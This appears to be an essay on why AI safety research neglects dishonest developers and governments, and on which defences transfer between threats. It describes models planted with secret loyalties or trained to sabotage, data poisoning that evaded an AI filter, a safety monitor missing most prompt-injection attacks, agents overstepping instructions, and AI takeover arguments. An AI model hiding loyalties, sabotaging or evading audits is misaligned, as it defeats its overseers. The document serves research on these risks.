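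Employers and funders can also influence people they don't pay. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers, and many of the others were outsiders' projects that its staff joined or mentored. A student who hopes to work there might choose a subject the company values, long before applying. Such influence could affect far more than 16 per cent of papers, but a search of acknowledgements can't detect it.

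### What companies gain from research

Company money could explain what company researchers publish, even if it can't explain the whole field. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for a company to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Training with human feedback fits these incentives because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful.

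Companies have little incentive to study model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave. The research doesn't improve the product, and news about it could alarm the public. It might also provide evidence for new regulation, or expose the company to claims of negligence by showing that it knew of a danger. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on model organisms among the 80 in their sample and didn't expect companies' incentives to improve much.

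Companies presumably have even less of a profit motive to fund research on dishonest developers. A company that published a method for hiding a model's loyalty to its chief executive would invite questions about its own models, but it would benefit from catching a disloyal engineer. The profit explanation therefore predicts that company researchers will write about insiders and say little about executives, though nobody seems to have checked this.

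Strauss and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives may keep companies from doing or publicising research that could hurt sales or attract regulation. They point to lawsuits accusing Character.ai of offering addictive chatbots that encouraged self-harm among teenagers. These lawsuits show that a company's products may cause harm it has reason not to publicise, but not that anyone dropped or suppressed a study.

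If profit were the main cause, university researchers should show much more interest than company researchers in holding companies to account. Strauss and colleagues' data allow a crude test. The universities had about twice as many safety papers as the companies, and also about twice as many on disclosure, auditing and standards (15 compared with 7). These counts are small, and many audits don't treat the company as dishonest, but the data give no sign that university researchers focus more on these topics than company researchers do.

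Company researchers may also have motives other than profit. Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies in their sample named reducing large-scale AI risks as an important reason for their founding, but they left employees' values out of their analysis because it was unclear which subjects those values would lead employees to study. Someone who joined a company out of fear of misaligned AI would probably choose to study misalignment whatever management wanted.

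### Access to what institutions do

Outsiders can't watch a company use its models internally, and have even less chance of watching an intelligence agency use one on classified data. Ball and Hackemann add that companies often keep their alignment policies, methods and training data secret, even for models they sell to the public.

If lack of access is the obstacle, we would expect research to concentrate on what outsiders can test. Research on governments fits this prediction quite well. Many people have asked Chinese chatbots about Tiananmen, which anyone can do, but there is little technical work on how governments use models for surveillance or in their armies.

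The explanation works less well for developers. Lamerton and Roger trained small open-weight models to have secret loyalties, so they could study these loyalties without access to a company's secrets. Researchers who worry about scheming models do much the same. Outsiders can develop a way to look for planted loyalties even if secrecy stops them from finding out whether a particular company has planted one.

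Access and employment may matter more in combination than either does alone. Company staff can see how their employer uses its models, so secrecy does not explain their research choices. However, they have the least incentive to publish a paper about abuse. Outsiders are freer to publish but have less information about how companies use their models.

### Trusting the owner

Computer security usually starts from the interests of a system's owner. The owner decides who may use the system, and the security engineer keeps everyone else out. AI safety researchers who borrow this approach will tend to treat the developer as the defender, often without saying so.

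Definitions of alignment can contain the same assumption. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. The paper refers to the developer rather than the user because companies normally limit what their models will do for customers. As an example of what could happen without such limits, it cites an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, that version suggested assassinating leading people in the field.

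In that case it makes sense to trust the developer, who is trying to stop a dangerous user. But an aligned system can still do harm if its developer wants it to. Guest and colleagues' definition didn't stop them from recognising this threat, but they had to treat it as a separate problem. They call it the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with.

Early research agendas may have strengthened the habit. Roytburg and Miller trace much of technical AI safety to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. It set out five problems: negative side effects (damage done while carrying out a task), reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what people wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training).

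None of the five involves a person who wants to cause harm. A field that grew from this list would naturally study misbehaving models. Malicious users, like developers and governments, aren't on the list, yet they now receive a great deal of attention. The early agenda may explain why developers and governments were missing at the start, but it can't explain why researchers later added malicious users and not the other two.

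Computer security researchers don't always assume that a system's owner can be trusted. End-to-end encryption, for example, prevents a messaging company from reading the messages it carries. AI researchers could treat a model's developer the same way, so the habit of trusting developers explains why there is little technical research on them as a threat, but doesn't justify it.

### What researchers can score

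Jailbreaks are unusually convenient to study. A researcher needs only a public chatbot, a list of forbidden requests and a way to count how often it complies. The company that runs the chatbot may welcome the result because it wants to fix the fault.

Abuse of authority is much harder to score. If a minister tells an agent to delete contracts, the right response depends on whether the deletion is legal and whether the minister is hiding something. The agent may be unable to tell either from the request. Benchmark designers can specify these facts, but they then have to make legal and political judgements that reviewers may dispute.

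The best evidence on researchers' own experience is indirect. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They examined why so few studies in these fields involve human subjects, but didn't ask how researchers choose which threats to study.

Several interviewees complained that researchers are drawn to numerical measures. One industry researcher described an "obsession with a single metric". A doctoral student's adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and reach human-level AI, so the student had decided to "shoehorn in" more important questions while keeping the work looking like an ordinary AI doctorate.

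Cost is another reason. One interviewee estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. A third said field research, which depends on building partnerships, might take ten times as long and still produce a smaller study. Research on how a police force uses a model would face the same difficulty and also need the police's cooperation.

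The survey gives less support to the idea that career pressure decides what people study. Participants rated how much various obstacles had affected their research with human subjects, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact):

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
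| Effect on career | 0.9 |

Time and money came well ahead of careers and publication. But these concerns could overlap, since a researcher who needs to publish quickly will feel short of time. The participants also came mainly from a conference on safe and ethical AI, which people who had left the field for career reasons were unlikely to attend. A paper accusing an employer of abuse could also damage a career in ways that a study with volunteers would not.

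Chatbot refusals are easy to count, which explains fairly well why research on governments concentrates on what chatbots refuse to say. But threats from developers can also be measured. An experimenter who plants a secret loyalty in a model knows the right answer and can count how many auditors find it. Difficulty of measurement therefore doesn't explain why such experiments were rare before 2026.

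### Impact statements

Researchers may also give little thought to who could misuse their work. In 2020 NeurIPS tried to change this by requiring every paper to state its broader impact, both good and bad.

Ashurst and colleagues found that the statements averaged 169 words, although one, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". The rate was 25 per cent for theory papers, whose authors had explicit permission to opt out, and 2 per cent for papers on applications. An earlier survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues found that just under half of authors spent less than an hour on their statement.

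Authors also tended to stress the benefits. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words similar in meaning to "positive" and 3.6 similar to "negative". The measure is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge, because a statement can describe a benefit without using any such word.

Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have an incentive to discuss minor risks, or ones that don't threaten their own organisation. The opt-out rates don't support this. They were 11 per cent for papers by academics alone, 9 per cent for mixed teams and 7 per cent for industry alone. But an industry author could write a long statement without mentioning the employer's conduct, so someone would have to read the statements to test the idea.

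Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. According to Ashurst and colleagues, common subjects included bias (24 per cent of statements), robustness and reliability (21 per cent), privacy (19 per cent), the environment (10 per cent) and labour (6 per cent). Concentrated power isn't on that list, though concerns about privacy can include concerns about governments.

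In the full set of 1,898 statements, the word "surveillance" appears 79 times and "malicious" 113 times, so each appears in at most 6 per cent of statements. Authors in 2020 therefore seem to have thought about surveillance nearly as often as about malicious people. Research on malicious users then grew enormously, but research on surveillance did not become a recognised branch of AI safety. Word counts can't settle the matter, because a company may be doing the surveillance and an author can describe an attacker in other words. Still, they suggest that awareness alone doesn't determine what researchers study.

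NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021. ICML still asks for impact statements, and its 2026 call for papers limits the main text to eight pages but sets no limit for the statement, so including one doesn't reduce the space for research. Under ICML's guidelines, "substantial discussion is not required" where the consequences are well-established ones of advancing machine learning, and authors can use a ready-made sentence instead. Ball and Hackemann object to this exemption because they think it discourages serious thought, although the guidelines also encourage authors to consider particular risks.

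They are probably right that it lowers the quality of the statements. It is less likely to affect which threats researchers study, because authors usually write the statement after finishing the research. A funder that asked the same questions before awarding a grant would have more influence over that choice.

### Whether there is a technical remedy

The best reason for technical researchers to leave a problem alone is that their skills can't solve it. Guest and colleagues mostly propose legal measures and limits on access to address the bad principal problem. They want governments to keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters, limit the open release of the most powerful models and punish misuse. They give technical work a smaller role, such as fixing software flaws that a malicious actor might exploit.

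Most of these remedies rely on a government that wants to prevent the harm. Ball and Hackemann observe that the debate has not yet produced an answer for cases where the state itself is malicious or a company operates beyond the reach of the law. The independent benchmarks they propose are a technical response to such cases.

Some work on threats from developers is both legal and technical, such as audits for secret loyalties, which need legal powers and detection methods. The lack of a purely technical solution is therefore a reason for technical researchers to work with lawyers rather than avoid the problem.

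Tractability would be a better explanation if researchers had tried and failed, as has happened elsewhere in AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, was once a leading supporter of the mathematical work known as agent foundations. According to Delaney and colleagues, it moved away from the subject because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time.

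Researchers don't appear to have retreated from work on dishonest developers in the same way. Lamerton and Roger's unsuccessful audits date from 2026, so they can't have discouraged anyone before then. Lamerton and Roger also got more promising results from searching training data, so it is too soon to give up.

### Caution

Some researchers may avoid these subjects because they fear the consequences for themselves or for everyone else. A researcher who accuses a government might lose a grant or a visa, and one who accuses an employer might lose a job. Such risks plausibly deter people, but there seem to be no figures on how many.

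The concentration of research on China fits this explanation, since a researcher in Europe or the United States risks less by testing Chinese censorship than by investigating the local police. But it could equally be explained by the fact that China publishes its rules, has models that are easy to test, and censors a great deal. Comparing researchers who study their own government with those who study a foreign one would be more informative, especially if the comparison included people with permanent jobs.

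Public funding creates a similar problem. Governments can fill gaps that companies leave. For example, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with formal safety guarantees, a subject that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. But nobody appears to have studied whether governments would as readily fund research on abuse by their own ministries.

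Some caution comes from fear of helping someone plotting to seize power, rather than fear for one's career. This fear has led 80,000 Hours to advise most people against working directly on extreme power concentration for now. If researchers take such advice, or share their findings only in private, a count of published papers will understate how much work exists. Such caution gives little reason to avoid research on audits.

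### Telling an excuse from a bias

Researchers have a good reason to do little technical research on threats from developers and governments if more of it would achieve little or do harm. A reason that leads them to avoid useful work counts as a bias, even if it is understandable for each of them.

| Explanation | Excuse or bias? | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and funders | Bias | Compare the adversaries in papers with and without company support |
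| Lack of access | Excuse for not measuring real conduct, but not for lacking methods | See whether research grows when auditors gain access |
| Trust in the owner | Bias | Ask reviewers to judge two versions of a proposal, one with an outside attacker and one with a dishonest developer |
| Ease of measurement | Mostly bias, though the extra cost is real | See whether papers follow the release of a good benchmark on abuse of authority |
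| Lack of reflection | Bias | Ask some grant applicants about misuse by institutions before they choose a project, and compare their choices with those of others |
| No technical remedy | Excuse, if true | Have one team plant secret loyalties while others try to find them |
| Caution | Excuse if publication would help plotters, bias if researchers fear for their careers | Ask researchers anonymously which projects they dropped and why |

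Researchers have begun the test of technical remedies but have not done the others. Comparing papers by funding should become easier, because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires the final version of every accepted paper to state relevant conflicts of interest and sources of financial support. The comparison would still miss students who avoid a subject in the hope of getting a job later.

On present evidence, the most plausible reasons that malicious users receive more technical research than developers and governments are that researchers trust the model's owner and that user attacks are easier to measure. Jailbreak research makes the usual assumption that an honest company is under attack, costs little and produces a clear score. Direct dependence on the tracked funders is the weakest explanation because it applies to too few papers. The lack of a technical remedy is also a weak explanation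 for developers, but a stronger one for a government that runs its own models and ignores its courts.

This ranking is inferred from what researchers publish, since no survey seems to have asked them why they study one threat rather than another. Such a survey should include people who considered studying threats from developers or governments and decided against it, because published papers don't include their reasons.

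## Whether research on one threat protects against the others

The small number of papers on threats from developers and governments would matter less if research on misbehaving models also protected people against those threats. An audit might reveal a model's hidden aim whether the aim arose by accident or a chief executive put it there. But a lot depends on who applies the method, and research on one threat can make another worse, since a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a tyrant.

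### Tools that could serve twice

Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on his research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems are agents, a person will misuse one by giving it an order and leaving it to work alone. From then on, it behaves much like an agent that chose the same aim itself.

The technical work overlaps too, according to Ngo. A company can monitor its users and its models with much of the same equipment. A model that hides its aims until the right moment resembles one with a backdoor, because in both cases certain inputs drastically change the model's behaviour. Secret messages between AI systems have something in common with jailbreaks, since in both cases one party gives a model an input that makes it do harm.

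In most of these examples, an honest company uses the tools. If the company is the adversary, it may control the tool, the evidence or the person who reads the results.

An audit that can catch a model sabotaging a company may not protect against a model that secretly serves the company's leaders. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's own audits would detect models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three saboteurs and did not flag two harmless models. The test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. It also tested Anthropic's ability to protect itself. A model secretly loyal to Anthropic's leaders would not be sabotaging the company, and staff who found it would have to report it to the leaders it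 served.

Forethought therefore prefers independent auditors. It wants them to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its full change history. If a company refuses, Forethought would accept a full audit by an internal team, with more limited access for outsiders. That compromise could catch a disloyal engineer, but it offers little protection against leaders who control the internal team. *AI Integrity* mentions the Volkswagen emissions fraud as a precedent for abuse by executives. Volkswagen's cars recognised official tests and polluted less during them.

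Auditors also need to know that customers receive the model they examined. Forethought has proposed computing a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing it in several safe places. If outsiders hold a copy of the fingerprint and can check the model in use against it, the company can't secretly replace the model. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the original model was honest.

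Interpretability might reveal a model's secret loyalty even if it never appears in conversation. Anyone with the weights can try it, so a ministry could examine an open-weight model without the developer's help. For a closed model, the ministry would need the developer to give an auditor access. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists whether the method would work as an open question.

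Lamerton and Roger found that searching the training data worked better than conversation, but searching has limits even when the data are genuine. *AI Integrity* describes Phantom Transfer, an attack on training data. Researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked, and the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

### Security against the people in charge

Information security perhaps protects against the widest range of these threats. A foreign spy, a disloyal engineer and a misaligned agent could all tamper with a model's training, and strict access controls and tamper-proof logs would hinder each of them. A company has good reasons to run these defences itself.

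Executives are harder to restrain because, as *AI Integrity* points out, they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. To make security hold even against them, Forethought wants several people to approve access to models without safeguards, different teams to control different stages of development, and more than one person to review all the code. A chief executive would then need several accomplices, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan.

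These arrangements depend on people understanding what they approve, which is becoming less certain. By November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. They also quote a company admitting that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Companies increasingly use AI agents to check the work of other agents. If the leaders control all of these agents, replacing human reviewers with them weakens protection against both the leaders and misaligned models.

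Checking a model against published rules of behaviour takes less technical access. A customer can compare a company's rules with what its model does, and an employee can point to a breach. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, accepts that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance might deal with loyalties that a company states openly. But people who plant a secret loyalty design it to escape such scrutiny. They would try to make it harder to find than the paper's example of a leading model, already in public use, that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

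### How a planted loyalty differs from a fault

Some existing research may transfer poorly even when auditors have full access. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that backdoor researchers usually study an attacker who decides in advance what will trigger the model and what it will then do. Forethought places secret loyalties on two scales, the range of circumstances in which the model acts and the range of things it might do.

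An ordinary backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales. At the broad end, a model may have no trigger phrase to search for and would look more like one scheming for its own purposes. Research on scheming might therefore be more useful than research on backdoors for finding the most sophisticated loyalties.

A planted loyalty has a beneficiary, unlike an accidental fault. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats this as an advantage for defenders, who can test how a model behaves when a particular person stands to gain. The auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment did somewhat better once they knew whom the model favoured. Researchers who study only accidental misalignment have no reason to develop such tests, so even generous funding for their work would leave part of the problem unaddressed.

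### The argument that alignment increases misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the two threats pull against each other. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. Their argument has five steps:

1. An AGI could dominate humanity if it tried.
2. A misaligned AGI would probably try, because power is useful for almost any goal.
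3. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of the people it was aligned with.
4. Those people would have unmatched power over everyone else, and nobody can be trusted with that much.
5. Without alignment, nobody could rely on an AGI to carry out a long plan for them.

Better alignment therefore reduces the risk of a takeover by AI but increases the risk of a takeover by people, if nothing else changes.

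The first step is nearly true by definition, although it leaves open whether anyone will build such a system. The second is more controversial. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has argued that extreme power may not serve a goal any better than moderate power does, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no natural stopping point.

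Another objection is that an AGI might follow habits suited to particular situations instead of pursuing one goal everywhere. They answer that such an AGI could probably still plan, and that training could reward power-seeking habits. They claim only that the argument is credible, which seems fair. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went far beyond their instructions, but apparently in pursuit of an assigned task, so that incident doesn't settle the matter.

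Steps three and four depend on whose goals the system follows. If it took account of everyone whose interests matter morally, no group would be left out for it to oppress. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, so they conclude that alignment and misuse trade off in practice, not that one logically implies the other. They worry that someone could use the same methods to realign the system with a smaller group. Step four also requires that group to have a large lead over its rivals.

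Step five seems the weakest. Alignment comes in degrees, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that a partly aligned system might obey well enough to help with one catastrophic act. Forethought adds that someone plotting a coup might unknowingly use an AI system that only pretends to be loyal. The coup could succeed until the system took power for itself. Poor alignment therefore protects against a human coup only if it is obvious enough to deter the plotter.

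It also matters whether a system shares a ruler's current goals or follows him whatever he wants. The first kind could diverge from him when he changes his mind. The second is less likely to become misaligned but better suited to a long campaign of repression. Which kind current training produces is still an open question.

### Why a trade-off doesn't make alignment a mistake

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a misaligned AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and an aligned one has a 10 per cent chance because of the people who control it. If developers have a 50 per cent chance of aligning it, the total risk is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 per cent. If research raises their chance of success to 80 per cent, the total risk falls to 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per cent.

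The part of the risk due to people rises from 5 to 8 percentage points. Despite this trade-off, the research is still well worth doing, though with different numbers it might not be. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, better alignment reduces the total risk whenever a misaligned system is more dangerous than an aligned one used by its controllers.

Under the same numbers, success in one area can also make another more urgent. Halving the danger from controllers would remove 2.5 percentage points of risk if the chance of alignment is 50 per cent, and 4 points if it is 80 per cent. Someone who expects alignment research to go well should therefore care more about the threats from developers and governments, provided that powerful systems are still coming.

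### Methods that ease or worsen the trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think training on feedback probably worsens the trade-off, because it makes models more helpful and honest and therefore better at carrying out harmful plans. It also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals are easy to bypass or remove.

They have similar doubts about representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It could make a model more honest or more deceitful. Anyone can attempt a jailbreak, but this method requires access to the model's internals. For a closed model, normally only the developer or a thief has that access, so the people with the most precise control over the model are those its safeguards restrain least.

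Robustness, control and good governance look better to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the model's goals, although they concede that a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to redirect. Auditors would presumably also find it harder to provoke such a model into revealing a hidden loyalty, and citizens would find it harder to get around its censorship.

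Control methods help an honest company use a model that may be misaligned, but a dishonest company could use them to get work out of AI systems it doesn't trust. They protect the public from the company only if they restrain the people giving the orders, for instance by letting outsiders read the logs.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour governance measures such as slowing the race between companies, independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm. They see no clear reason why reducing misalignment in these ways would increase misuse, or the reverse. That is plausible if misuse is treated as a single category, but if developers and governments are treated as separate threats, protecting against developers can increase the threat from governments, because an official who can stop a dangerous company can also put pressure on an honest one.

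They examined only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative, but their practical suggestions don't depend on all of it being right. They want safety tests to consider misuse by a model's designers as well as its users, and alignment papers to include a short assessment of how malicious people might use the method.

### Terrorists, state laboratories and open models

Ngo used the example of biological weapons to show that the same danger can call for opposite policies. Someone worried about terrorists will want companies to keep the weights of capable models private. But Ngo thinks military programmes are probably behind most of the worst biological weapons. A state with such a programme will have capable AI whatever companies publish, while open models could help everyone else prepare defences. Someone worried mainly about states might therefore want more open models.

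The example is convincing for a state with strong AI laboratories of its own, but a weaker state might gain as much from a free model as a terrorist group would. Defenders also don't always need a model that everyone can download. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors, AI safety institutes, and both the executive and the legislature. This keeps the capabilities away from terrorists without giving a single leader exclusive access.

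That compromise works only if the trusted parties are independent of one another. If one government controls them all, an open model may be the only kind its citizens can use without its permission. No single policy on open models therefore suits all four threats.

Ngo suggested replacing the concepts of misuse and misalignment with that of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately, whether people or AIs are in charge. His example supports part of this, since the size of the group affects the right policy more than whether a human leads it. But who is in charge matters a great deal for audits, because a coalition that includes the company's leaders can decide what the auditors see.

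### One safety system on two benchmarks

One experiment suggests that defences may not transfer even between attacks by outsiders. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used two benchmarks to test a safety system that checks an AI agent's actions before it takes them, using fixed rules and a language model.

In AgentHarm, users ask an agent to commit crimes against other people. The system caught all 176 harmful cases and wrongly flagged none of the 176 harmless ones. In AgentDojo, outsiders try to turn an agent against the organisation that deployed it, and the system caught only 4 of 27 attacks (14.8 per cent). With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.9 to 32.5 per cent.

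The benchmarks differ in their agents' tools as well as in the victim. Zhang and Jiang had derived the fixed rules from patterns in AgentHarm, where agents often run commands on a computer. The rules hardly covered the tools that AgentDojo's agents use, such as those for payments, email and calendars. The perfect score on AgentHarm is therefore partly due to rules written with that benchmark in mind.

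The researchers tested whether attacks on an agent's owner are harder to recognise in general by giving the same cases to an ordinary language model without any special preparation. It caught 62.7 per cent of the harmful cases in AgentHarm and 59.3 per cent (16 of 27) in AgentDojo. They concluded that the rules, not the type of harm, had caused most of the gap. This comparison may be too favourable to the language model, because for AgentDojo they showed it a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's planned action, which probably made the harm easier to see.

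The experiment is decent evidence that a high score on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance against a different kind of attack. The organisation that deployed the agent was the victim in all 27 attacks, so the experiment isn't evidence about dishonest developers or governments. It is still relevant to the ministry with the missing contracts. Deleting a file is harmless or disastrous depending on what the owner wanted, and Zhang and Jiang think a defence needs information about what belongs to the owner, whom the owner trusts and what the owner has authorised. If the vendor might be disloyal, the ministry would also have to get that defence from someone else.

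### Methods and threats compared

The entries below are judgements based on the arguments and experiments above, not measured effects. The developer column covers the case where the company's leaders are dishonest, and the government column covers the case where the state commands the developer or runs the model itself.

| Method | Misbehaving models | Malicious users | Dishonest developers | Governments in command |
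|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Helps | Helps through refusals, but may harm by making models more capable helpers | May harm | May harm, for example by improving censorship |
| Representation engineering | Helps | Does little for closed models, may harm with open ones | May harm | May harm |
| Interpretability | Helps | Does little | Helps if outsiders have the weights | Helps if outsiders have the weights |
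| Audits run by the company | Helps | Helps | Does nothing against leaders who control the audit | Does nothing if the state controls the company |
| Independent audits with full access | Helps | Helps | Helps if the evidence is genuine | Helps only if auditors are independent of the state |
| Security that also binds executives | Helps | Helps against theft | Helps | Does little |
| Published rules of behaviour | Helps | Helps | Helps against open bias, does little against secret loyalties | May harm if the state dictates the rules |
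| Filters and monitoring of users | Helps a little | Helps | Does nothing | May harm, through censorship and surveillance |
| Robustness | Helps, but may harm if the goals are bad | Helps | May harm by making audits harder | May harm by making censorship harder to evade |
| Control | Helps | Helps a little | Helps if outsiders can read the logs, otherwise may harm | May harm |
| Open weights | May harm | May harm | Helps by spreading access and allowing inspection | Helps citizens and defenders, but may harm by arming weaker states |
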